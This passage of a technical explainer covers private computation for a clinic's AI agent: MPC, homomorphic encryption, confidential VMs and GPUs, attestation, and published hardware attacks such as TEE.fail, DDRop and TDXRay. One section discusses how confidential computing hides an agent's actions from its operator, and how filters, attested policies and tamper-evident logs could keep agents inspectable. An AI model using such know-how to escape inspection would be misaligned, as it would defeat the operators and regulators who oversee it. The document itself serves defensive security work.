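and each server can work out its share of the result alone. With u = 12 and v = 9, w is 108, or 8 modulo 100. For a = 37 and b = 25, d is 25 and e is 16. The sum is 8 + 225 + 192 + 400 = 825, or 25 modulo 100, which matches 37 × 25 = 925.

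Every multiplication of this kind requires an exchange of messages. The servers can combine many multiplications into one exchange, but a language model has dozens of layers that must run in order, and some steps need several exchanges each. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this traffic and repeated interaction as the main overheads of MPC.

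MPC also depends on the servers' owners not pooling their shares. If one operator runs both servers, it can combine the shares and read the clinic's data. To prevent this, the clinic would have to hire two companies it trusts not to collude, or run one of the servers itself.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) needs only one server. The clinic encrypts its data, the server computes on the encrypted numbers, and only the clinic can decrypt the answer. These schemes hide data by adding a little random noise, and the noise grows as the server computes.

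A toy version of a scheme from 2010 shows the problem. The secret key is an odd number p, here 101. To encrypt a bit m, the clinic picks a small random r and a random q and computes

c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt c, the clinic divides it by p and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). Suppose p = 101. With r = 3 and q = 5, the bit 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 505 = 512. With r = 4 and q = 7, the bit 0 becomes 0 + 8 + 707 = 715. The server, which doesn't know p, multiplies the two encrypted numbers and gets 366,080. The clinic divides that by 101 and gets a remainder of 56, which is even, so it correctly reads the product of the two bits as 0.

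The remainders were 7 and 8 before the multiplication and 56 after it. If the server multiplies by 512 again, the remainder should be 56 × 7 = 392, but that is larger than the key. The clinic gets 392 − 303 = 89, which is odd, so it reads 1 instead of the correct answer, 0. Real schemes use far larger numbers, but they also allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row.

Bootstrapping removes this limit. The clinic gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server runs the decryption procedure as one more encrypted computation. This produces a new encryption of the same value, containing only the noise from that procedure, and the server never sees the value or the key.

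Most work on running language models on encrypted data uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted object and computes on them together. CKKS can add, multiply and shift numbers, but it cannot divide or take exponentials. Programmers approximate those functions with polynomials, which quickly use up the multiplications allowed before the encrypted data must be refreshed, a step called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 bootstraps to process one prompt of 128 tokens.

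### How slow is it?

Recent FHE papers mostly test Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters. Jayashankar and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it takes to process a prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) and *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) estimated the time to generate one token of the answer by adding up the times of the separate steps.

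| Source | Task | Hardware | Time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 128-token prompt | 1 B200 | 241 s | 12,000 |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 128-token prompt | 8 B200s | 43 s | 2,200 |
| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | 3,200 |
| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt | 8 H100s | 25.3 s | 840 |
| Fan and colleagues | 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | 366 s | 12,000 |
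| Yu and colleagues, Cachemir | One output token | 1 A100 | 97 s | Up to 12,000 |
| Yu and colleagues, ROSETTA | One output token | 1 A100 | 311 s | Up to 39,000 |

The prompt slowdowns are relative to the 0.02 to 0.03 seconds that Jayashankar et al. give for an unencrypted run on one GPU of the same type. The output-token slowdowns are relative to a rough estimate of the unencrypted time. At two bytes per parameter the model takes up 16 GB, and an A100 reads about 2 TB per second, so an unencrypted token takes at least 8 ms. The fastest prompt time, 20 seconds, is for a system called Sylph running on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, as cited in You et al.

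Forough and colleagues put the overhead of FHE and MPC at 100 to 10,000 times. Measurements of FHE on a single GPU fall in the upper part of that range or slightly above it. The only run below 1,000 times, by You and colleagues, used eight GPUs. The overhead per letter is probably worse than the waiting time suggests, because an ordinary server processes many customers' requests together, and Jayashankar and colleagues leave doing this with encrypted requests to future work.

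The figures for output tokens are the least certain. When the ROSETTA team reran Cachemir's method in its own software, a token took 8.16 minutes, five times as long as the Cachemir paper reports. By each paper's own figures, a 300-token letter would take about 8 hours with Cachemir and 26 hours with ROSETTA. Memory is also a problem. Cachemir's encrypted KV cache for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 GB, over a hundred times its normal size.

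The answers seem to get only slightly worse. ROSETTA's approximations raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 1.6%. Fan and colleagues found that perplexity rose from 12.67 to 12.79 when they ran their approximations without encryption, but they give no figure for the encrypted run.

How much MPC slows a model down depends heavily on the hardware used for the unencrypted run. BOLT, a 2024 system that combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, took 91 seconds to run the small model BERT-Base on 128 tokens over a local network, according to Jayashankar and colleagues. That is about 180 times as long as an unencrypted run on an ordinary processor and 10,000 to 18,000 times as long as one on a GPU. PUMA, a three-server system from 2023, took about five minutes to generate one token with the larger LLaMA-7B.

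Newer MPC systems use GPUs. *FuseFSS* (2026) gives each of two servers one GPU and prepares key material before each request, so a fair comparison has to include the preparation time as well as the time spent waiting for a response. Faster networks won't remove all the overhead. *Federated Inference* (2026) found in tests on small networks that much of the extra time came from computation and remained even without network communication.

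Even a fast version of FHE would not protect all of agent A. A's control program has to read the model's reply to know which tool to call, so it needs the decryption key. If the program runs on the rented server, the operator can copy the key from memory. To prevent this, the clinic would have to run the control program in its own building and rent only the model. Jayashankar and colleagues note that FHE also doesn't guarantee that the server computed the right answer. Nor does it hide how many tokens went in and out.

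Suggested uses include a hospital's disease-prediction model, where a doctor can wait tens of seconds for a result. That seems realistic for a single question with a short answer, but not for an agent that calls a model repeatedly.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

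The statement says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs would not remove them. It also says they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics chosen to resist quantum computers.

It doesn't say which algorithms are affected, what key lengths are at risk, how much computing an attack would need, or whether anyone has carried one out against a working system. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so nobody outside can check how serious the weaknesses are. Publishing the details before others had time to prepare would be worse, though.

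The recommended remedy, NIST's post-quantum standards, replaces the public-key methods that computers use to agree on keys and sign messages, but not AES, the cipher that typically protects stored data. The NSA's list of quantum-resistant algorithms, as Stern (2026) presented it in March, also keeps AES-256. This suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods, and that a recording of A's messages is at more risk than a stolen disk. But the list predates the announcement, and the joint statement includes no assurance that AES is safe.

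The companies' models had already produced public results in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES. The AES attack covered seven of AES-128's ten rounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither attack affected systems in use.

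The HAWK result shows that a post-quantum design can also fail. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that AI code-breaking could hardly have come at a better time, because the world is just now choosing replacements and can test them before adopting them. Green added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems these methods depend on.

### Replacing an algorithm

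An operator first has to find every place that uses the old algorithm, including backups, software updates and the connections between A, the key service and the clinic's database. This is easier if each encrypted file and message is labeled with its algorithm and key version. With those labels, A can read old files while it encrypts new ones with the replacement algorithm.

For messages, the two computers can run an old and a new key agreement together and derive the shared key from both results, so an eavesdropper has to break both. This protects A if the new method turns out to have a flaw, as HAWK did, and it adds little delay. The NSA lists ML-KEM-1024 for key agreement and ML-DSA-87 for most signatures.

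The work needed to protect stored data depends on which algorithm has failed. If the key-wrapping method is weak, the key service can issue new data keys and wrap them with a safer method, but A still has to re-encrypt its files if an intruder may already have copied the old wrapped keys. If the data cipher has failed, A has to re-encrypt everything. In both cases, the operator must then disable the old algorithm, because an intruder who can interfere with the start of a connection may otherwise be able to force both computers to use it.

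Such changes usually take years. In June 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) directed US federal agencies to migrate on an accelerated schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner. If the clinic depends on a smaller operator, it should ask when that operator plans to finish.

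If A switches to a new algorithm, messages that an intruder has already copied are still encrypted with the old one. Data that the clinic "erased" by destroying a key carries a similar risk, because anyone who kept the encrypted files could read them if the cipher later failed.

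## Encrypted virtual machines and proof of what they run

Agent A has to decrypt a patient's record to work on it, because computing on encrypted data is far too slow for an agent. Processor makers offer a compromise in which the record is readable inside the processor chip, but the chip encrypts whatever it writes to memory, using a key that the operator can't obtain. A virtual machine with this protection is called a confidential virtual machine. The clinic still has to trust the chip's maker, but it no longer has to trust the operator's hypervisor or administrators.

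### A key for each machine

Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Each confidential machine gets its own temporary key, which never leaves the processor. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an encryption engine in the chip's memory controller encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. A's programs run unchanged. If the hypervisor copies A's frame 71, it gets only scrambled data.

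Encryption doesn't stop the hypervisor from overwriting A's memory or swapping two of A's frames by editing the nested page table, so the processor also checks who owns each frame. AMD's chips keep a table that records each frame's owner and the address the owner uses for it. The entry for frame 71 lists A's machine as the owner and A's frame 9 as the address. If the hypervisor or B's machine tries to write to frame 71, the processor blocks the write. If the hypervisor maps A's frame 9 to a different frame, the recorded address doesn't match and A gets an error instead of the wrong data.

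Intel instead uses a small module, signed by Intel and outside the hypervisor's control, to manage the nested page table for private memory. The hypervisor has to request each change from the module.

On a host with the November 2026 KVM flaw, B's owner could have pointed a table entry at frame 71, but would have read only encrypted data there. This is a large improvement for the clinic, although researchers have also found ways to attack confidential machines.

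Disks and network cards can't read A's private memory, so A has to copy outgoing data into a staging buffer in memory it shares with the host. The host can read this buffer, so A must encrypt the data first.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

The language model runs on a GPU, outside the processor's protection, and the operator could tap the connection between the two chips. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the H100. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, establishes a shared secret with a controller on the GPU. They derive dozens of keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic.

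To send a prompt to the model, the driver encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer. The GPU fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region that can cover about 90% of the GPU's memory. Data in that region, including the KV cache, is not encrypted, but a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from reading it. NVIDIA considers this sufficient because the H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, so an intruder would have to open the package to reach the wiring.

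Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading the whole 16 MB range of addresses through which a host controls the GPU. In ordinary mode, about 333,000 of the 4.2 million reads (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did. NVIDIA hasn't published what those registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether they reveal anything useful.

The GPU's confidential mode can't work without TDX, SEV-SNP or something similar. The driver's keys are in the virtual machine's memory, and so is the prompt before the driver encrypts it. If the operator could read that memory, encrypting the connection to the GPU wouldn't keep the prompt secret from them.

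The model server that A and B share also has to run in a confidential virtual machine, which keeps the operator out of both agents' KV caches. Both caches still belong to one process, so the virtual machine doesn't separate them from each other, and A still needs its salt.

Large models raise a further problem because they often run on several GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), two confidential tenants each used two GPUs of one NVIDIA B300 server at the same time. But software on the host sets up the links between the GPUs, and a tenant can't verify that software or the routes it has chosen. The GPUs encrypt the traffic on those links, which limits the damage. A tenant can also avoid the problem by using one GPU if the model fits. One B300 GPU has enough memory for the 140 GB of weights in Llama-2-70B.

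### Attestation, step by step

The clinic can't see from outside whether its virtual machine is confidential at all, or whether the operator has added a program that copies every letter. It finds out through attestation, a signed statement by hardware of which software it is running. The clinic's key service can use this to decide whether to release A's data key:

1. When A's machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the machine's initial contents. Trusted code in those contents then adds each program that it loads. In simplified form, m₀ = H(initial contents) and mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, program i), so a change to any program, or to their order, changes the final value.
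2. The key service sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. A's machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests a report from the processor.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement of the initial contents, the nonce, a hash of the public key and the version of its own firmware. The signature leads back to a certificate from AMD or Intel.
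4. The key service checks the signature, the firmware version and the measurements. It also checks the nonce, because the operator could otherwise send an old report from a machine that has since changed.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts A's data key with the public key in the report. Only A's machine has the private key needed to decrypt it.

A needs this key from outside because the processor's memory key is temporary. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that machines start and stop all the time, so data that must survive a restart needs a longer-lived secret. Attestation also removes a weakness of the ordinary key service, where A had to prove its identity with a credential the hypervisor could copy. The hypervisor can't use a copied attestation report because it doesn't have the private key.

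The GPU needs its own check before A's machine or the model server uses it. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates that ends with NVIDIA. The checking software uses its own copy of the last certificate, in case the driver supplies a false one. It also checks with NVIDIA that none of the five has been revoked. It then compares up to 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings with values NVIDIA has approved.

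If all this succeeds, the clinic knows that a genuine chip, with known firmware and its protection turned on, started exactly the software the clinic expected. The software could still be unsafe. If the library that fills in A's letter templates has a security flaw, the measurement will still match, because the flawed library is what the clinic approved. A prompt injection also leaves the measurement unchanged, because it arrives as data after the software has loaded. A hash is informative only if somebody has examined the code it was computed from.

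Attestation may not prove which server is on the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a common way of combining attestation with encrypted connections. An attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server but divert the connection to a compromised one. Sardar's group tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected systems included Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

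### Omega: many agents in one confidential machine

The simplest design gives every agent its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues found this impractical for large numbers of agents. AMD's chips support only about 500 such machines per host, and each took about 18 seconds to start. Checking everything an agent depends on took 25.5 seconds: 8.3 for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent.

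Omega, a system published in December 2025, puts many agents inside one confidential machine. It uses an SEV-SNP feature that divides the machine into privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, measures the software as it loads and sets the other levels' permissions. At the middle level, a platform handles storage, networking and the GPU, and an orchestrator starts agents and checks their actions. The agents and the model server run at the lowest level. The table that records the owner of each memory frame also records what each level may do with it, so the processor can stop an agent from reading the platform's memory.

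Omega can't give each agent its own privilege level because there are too few, so it separates the agents with ordinary page tables, which the platform writes. The platform is built on Linux, so a serious bug in its kernel could expose all the agents in the machine. If A and B shared one Omega machine, they would have better protection from the operator than in ordinary virtual machines, but possibly less from each other.

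Omega saves time on attestation by measuring only what has changed. The user checks the platform once, and the processor signs a report that links the nonce, the GPU's report and the key for an encrypted connection. Omega measures the model and the agent when they first load and stores the results. For each later request it measures only the input, the user's policy and the answer, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Twenty requests would need about 30 seconds of checking, compared with more than eight minutes if Omega repeated every step for each one.

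Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to verify this protocol. They proved that if the user accepts an answer, a genuine Omega machine computed it from the user's request, and the attacker has learned neither the request nor the answer. The proof assumes that AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation works correctly.

Omega also logs each agent's launches, model calls, tool calls and results, and returns the relevant part of the log with every answer. The log's format makes alterations detectable. The simplest way to do this is to chain hashes, as in the measurement of A's software, so that changing one entry changes every later hash. Omega encrypts the agents' long-term memory and numbers its entries with a counter that can't go backwards, which reveals whether the operator has restored an old copy.

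In tests on an H100, Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second, 181 times faster than a separate confidential machine did. Its agents used less than a tenth as much memory as agents in separate machines and exchanged messages three to seven times faster. Each step of an agent's work took 5% to 20% less time than with separate confidential machines, but 36% more than in containers with no such protection. The model's output speed was less than 3% lower than in unprotected systems, which roughly fits Bodea and colleagues' description of Omega as matching their performance, but the wait for the first token rose from 20 to 31 milliseconds.

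These results come from a prototype without the privilege levels or the measured start-up, so they don't yet show that the full design works. The researchers estimate the time that switching between privilege levels would add from a test in which switching to another level and back took about 0.01 milliseconds. An agent that takes ten steps would make 23 calls to the platform, with two such switches each, which adds less than half a millisecond. That delay seems negligible, and building the isolation correctly is probably the harder problem.

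Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks, side channels or an operator who refuses to run the machine. Its security also depends on components behaving as expected after they pass their checks, so it offers no defence if an intruder later takes over an approved tool.

### What confidential inference costs

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at 99.8% of their normal speed. Data transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU slow down much more, because each one needs encryption and some preparation. The transfer rate for one program fell from 55 GB to 11 GB per second, and some small copies took a third of a millisecond to set up.

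This matters for agents because they are often idle, and a server may move an idle agent's KV cache to main memory until the next request. At these rates, returning the 3.3 GB cache for a context of 10,000 tokens would take about 0.3 seconds instead of 0.06, and returning the 22 GB cache for 68,000 tokens would take 2 seconds instead of 0.4.

The total slowdown depends heavily on the model server's software. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM lost 26% of its throughput. Almost all of the loss came from six small copies that vLLM makes at every step of generating text. Each copy took over a millisecond longer than usual. By default, vLLM also tries to overlap transfers that confidential mode forces to run one after another. Turning this option off recovered 57% of the lost throughput in a similar test.

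*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found much the same on NVIDIA's B200. Well-configured software lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, while standard configurations lost 30% to 40%. On an H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty shrank as the server handled more prompts at once and as the prompts got longer.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang for Phala, and both companies sell confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) is probably a better guide to what an ordinary customer would get. Wang, Waqas and Smith work for Mozilla and rented a machine with one H100 from Google Cloud. Throughput was 11.5% to 21% higher in unprotected mode in most of their comparisons, and at a steady request rate, the first token arrived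 22% to 28% later in confidential mode. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity at first. Even a 40% overhead would be small compared with that of homomorphic encryption.

### Services in use

The largest public example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a user's device. It originally ran only on Apple's chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's datacenters, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview that summer.

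Apple also requires the host's software to be verified, rather than relying on confidential machines alone. It keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Entries can be added but not changed, and the ledger can be checked cryptographically. For the most sensitive components, attestation depends on at least two manufacturers, so one dishonest or compromised supplier can't defeat it alone. A separate confidential machine holds the keys, away from any input an attacker could send. Apple says it will publish all the software for inspection. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software for the same purpose.

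*Private AI Compute* describes a similar service for Google's own AI features, which runs Gemini models on the company's TPU chips and protects the user's connection with attestation and encryption. According to a Google technical brief, the system uses AMD's SEV-SNP, and each server starts work only after passing attestation. The user's device doesn't perform all of these checks between servers itself, so it has to trust them. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the design, but the review excluded the SEV-SNP platform, on which much of the design depends.

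The clinic can't run A on either service because each is for its owner's products. It could rent a confidential machine with a GPU, as Wang and colleagues did, or buy access to a model that runs in one. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers such access and says even its own staff can't see customers' data. Cohere plans to publish the software so auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak anything. Protecting a whole agent also means protecting its memory, tools and messages, and Forough and colleagues found no established system that covers these together with the model.

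### Who can still inspect the agent

An operator that can't read an agent's memory can't check it for signs of misuse. Suppose B's owner uses B to write malware. The operator can see how much computing B uses and which addresses it contacts, and can shut B down, but can't see the code. The same protection that keeps patient records private would hide the malware from the operator and from any authority that relies on the operator for evidence.

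One answer is to run the inspection inside the protected machine. Google seems to do this, since the components NCC Group reviewed there include "AI Safety Modules". A filter could examine each of A's letters and report to the operator only whether it found a problem. That releases at most one bit per letter, but even one bit can be sensitive if the filter secretly tests for a diagnosis. The clinic would need to know what the filter does, and attestation could then prove that the operator was running exactly that version.

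Attestation can cover rules as well as programs. An operator could refuse to connect an agent to the network until a report showed that an approved policy was in force, such as one that let A contact only the clinic's database and the booking agent. The operator would learn the rules without seeing any patient data. But Omega takes its policies from the agent's supplier and user, so B's owner could write one that allowed everything. To restrain a malicious owner, the operator or a regulator would have to set minimum rules that the owner couldn't remove.

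Bodea and colleagues intend regulators to use Omega's log to check afterwards whether an agent kept to its policy. A full log of A's work would contain patients' names, so the clinic shouldn't hand over all of it. If the log used a suitable chain of hashes, the clinic could reveal one entry and only the hashes of the others. The regulator could still confirm that the entry was genuine and in its original place. Each entry would need some random data added before hashing, because the regulator could otherwise check guesses about the hidden entries against their hashes.

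A log of this kind records what an agent did, but not whether it was right to do it. For example, A can send a letter with the wrong dose while following every rule about where it may send letters. Reading the log also requires its key. If only B's owner, who is also the suspect, has the key, the owner can refuse to open the log, and the operator can do little except switch B off.

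## How encrypted virtual machines have been broken

If A runs in a confidential virtual machine, an administrator can't simply copy a patient's record out of memory. This protection assumes that nobody tampers with the wiring between the processor and its memory, that the chip sets up its own defences correctly, that the host can't learn much by watching the machine from outside, and that the clinic can be sure an attestation report comes from the machine it is talking to. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found attacks that violate each of these assumptions. The amount of access each attack needs matters most to the clinic, because few intruders can open a server's case.

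### Reading the wires to memory

Someone who taps the wiring between the processor and a memory module sees only scrambled bits. The tap requires an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the two. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues described in *TEE.fail* a setup they had built for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment. It worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. WireTap, a similar attack published shortly before, worked only on the older DDR4, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

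The researchers didn't have the encryption key, but they didn't need it, because the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result. In AES-XTS, the method Intel uses, a 16-byte block P at address a becomes

C = E(P ⊕ Tₐ) ⊕ Tₐ

where E is AES encryption under the machine's secret key, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and Tₐ is a mask that depends only on the address and a second key. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. If the block that holds a patient's test result produces the same C on Monday and Thursday, an eavesdropper knows that the result hasn't changed.

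Cryptographic programs leak much more. To sign a message, a program commonly computes a small table of numbers and uses one entry for every few bits of its secret key. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key by recognising which entries were used. From a single signature, they extracted the key that backs an Intel server's attestation reports, on a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They also needed control of the operating system, partly to route the data they wanted through the one memory channel they could watch.

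That key is more useful to an intruder than the data on the server it came from. Whoever has it can use any computer to sign a report describing any software, and a key service that trusts every genuine Intel chip will accept the report. An intruder could therefore buy a server, extract its key at home and forge a report that describes A's software exactly, without going near A's server. If the clinic's key service checks nothing else, it will hand over A's data key. The intruder would still need A's encrypted files, but could immediately use anything else the service releases on the same terms, such as a database credential.

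Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's check for confidential GPUs with a report from a GPU in a different computer, while their own workload ran unprotected. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding didn't prevent this, because it stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone tapping the wires. OpenSSL's constant-time code, in which neither the timing nor the addresses read depend on the key, didn't prevent it either. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

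### Writes that never arrive

Battering RAM, also from October 2025, redirected memory accesses rather than only observing them. According to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025), it used an interposer costing under $50 to make two addresses lead to the same place in memory. This let attackers read and write data protected by SGX, Intel's technology for shielding single programs, and falsify attestation on AMD machines. The attack worked only on DDR4 memory, because DDR5's redesigned commands block it.

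*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on DDR5 memory that uses an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and the memory module. The interposer costs $159 in parts, takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. It makes the module discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because the encryption has no freshness check to confirm that data is the latest version written to its address.

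Suppose a doctor adds penicillin to a patient's allergy list while A is running. If the interposer drops that write, A keeps drafting letters from the old list. The effect is like restoring an old backup, except that only one write is lost.

The researchers used this on Intel's page tables, where it did far more damage. Intel's trusted module relies on its writes reaching memory. By making some of those writes vanish, the researchers gave their own virtual machine page-table entries of their choosing, which let it reach any physical address. They could then switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore everything, leaving the victim no sign of tampering. Each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debug mode on, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. They also gave a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate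 one, and it passed attestation.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a tag to detect altered data. It would protect other customers' machines from this tampering, but it doesn't prevent the forged measurement, which involves only memory encrypted under the attacker's own key. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider DDRop the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access to the machine once.

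### What freshness would cost

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for ordinary computers, had neither weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise that limit to 1 TB for servers, according to Chuang and colleagues.

To make every encryption different, the processor has to mix in a counter that changes with each write. To detect old data, it needs the current counter for every block of memory. The chip can't hold that many counters, so they have to be stored in memory, where an attacker can tamper with them. The usual solution is a tree in which each group of counters has its own counter one level up, and only the top of the tree stays inside the processor.

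Processors fetch memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so 1 TB of memory contains 2^40 / 2^6 = 2^34 blocks, or about 17 billion. If each 64-byte node of the tree covers eight blocks, the tree has twelve levels and takes up a seventh of the memory, or about 146 GB. Adding an 8-byte tag to each block takes another 128 GB. A simple design would use more than a quarter of the memory, and one read could require about a dozen more before the processor could verify the result. Caching would avoid most of the extra reads, and smaller counters would save space. But every customer would still lose some memory and speed, including those who don't worry about interposers.

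Chuang and colleagues say that combining large memories with the older guarantees needs more research. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption engine in existing chips, so these attacks will probably work for years. A compromise with less overhead might be to check freshness only for page tables. At 8 bytes for each 4 KB page, the lowest level of tables for 1 TB of memory takes 2 GB, and the tree needed to check that much data would be small. This check would probably have stopped DDRop's attack on TDX, but not the dropped update to the allergy list.

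For now, the practical remedy is to check where the processor is. A key service can reject reports from any chip that isn't on a list of machines in a guarded building, and Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain services are adopting such checks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related scheme in which the key service also gets proof of which organisation a machine belongs to. These checks stop an intruder who extracts a key at home, but not a technician who works in the guarded building.

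### Protection that failed at start-up

An administrator without physical access to the host can still control all its software, including the BIOS, which configures the hardware before the operating system starts. AMD's design treats this software as hostile, so a separate security processor on the chip fills in the table that records the owner of each frame of memory.

*Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, redirected the security processor's writes to a device that the team controlled. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the device was a graphics card, which could return the expected values if the security processor checked its work. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table remained uninitialised. The hypervisor could then change the table's protections, so an entry naming A as the owner of frame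 71 would no longer keep the hypervisor out.

In one attack, researchers read and changed the memory of a confidential virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious machine's attestation reports describe a harmless one. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, but no interposer. The researchers tested it on one Zen 5 chip and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable.

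This table is an obvious target because it has to protect itself as well as everything else, and it can't do so until something has set it up. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already attacked it on all three generations of AMD chips that support SEV-SNP, but Mior exploited a different flaw.

Skyfall, made public in the same week of November 2026, relied not on the table but on Transient Scheduler Attacks, the AMD flaws that leak data through the timing of instructions. To find data in its cache quickly, an AMD processor predicts the location from a short hash of the address. When two addresses have the same hash, the processor may briefly use the wrong data. *SKYFALL* showed that a program's addresses can collide in this way with the physical addresses that the processor uses internally.

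If a hypervisor deliberately makes a confidential virtual machine fail to start, the processor leaves some of that machine's saved state in the cache, where the hypervisor can recover it this way. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key, but they had altered the test machine to pause while the key was inside the processor core. A real attacker would have to run the victim in tiny steps to catch that moment, which is harder, but a tool for stepping through AMD's confidential machines already exists.

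AMD treated Mior and Skyfall as flaws to fix. It lists a firmware update for Mior and a processor update for Skyfall, both dated August 12. It planned to send server makers the complete platform updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some machines probably remained exposed after the details were public. Once the clinic's operator has installed the updates, the key service should stop accepting reports from older firmware.

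Hostile software can also interfere with what a protected program does, rather than read its data. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues did this on AMD's Zen processors by shifting the stack pointer, which tells a program where to find its current working data.

### Watching the tokenizer

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovered users' prompts from a TDX virtual machine without breaking its encryption or page tables. The attacker is a hostile operator who controls the hypervisor but never touches the hardware.

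Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. The tokenizer usually runs on the main processor, so the GPU's confidential mode doesn't protect it. Which parts of memory it reads depends on the words in the prompt, so someone who can track those reads can work out the words.

TDX hides the contents of memory, but it lets the hypervisor temporarily block individual pages, which is necessary for moving a virtual machine to another host. If the tokenizer tries to access a blocked page, the hypervisor receives a notice that reveals which 4 KB page it was. A test of the processor's cache then narrows the location to 64 bytes.

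The researchers first had to find the table, which spread Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens over 2,175 pages. This took about six hours. The layout stays the same until the program restarts, so after this search they needed to observe each prompt only once. They tested this on 500 short questions and 500 invented personal profiles.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
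| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles that revealed the Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |
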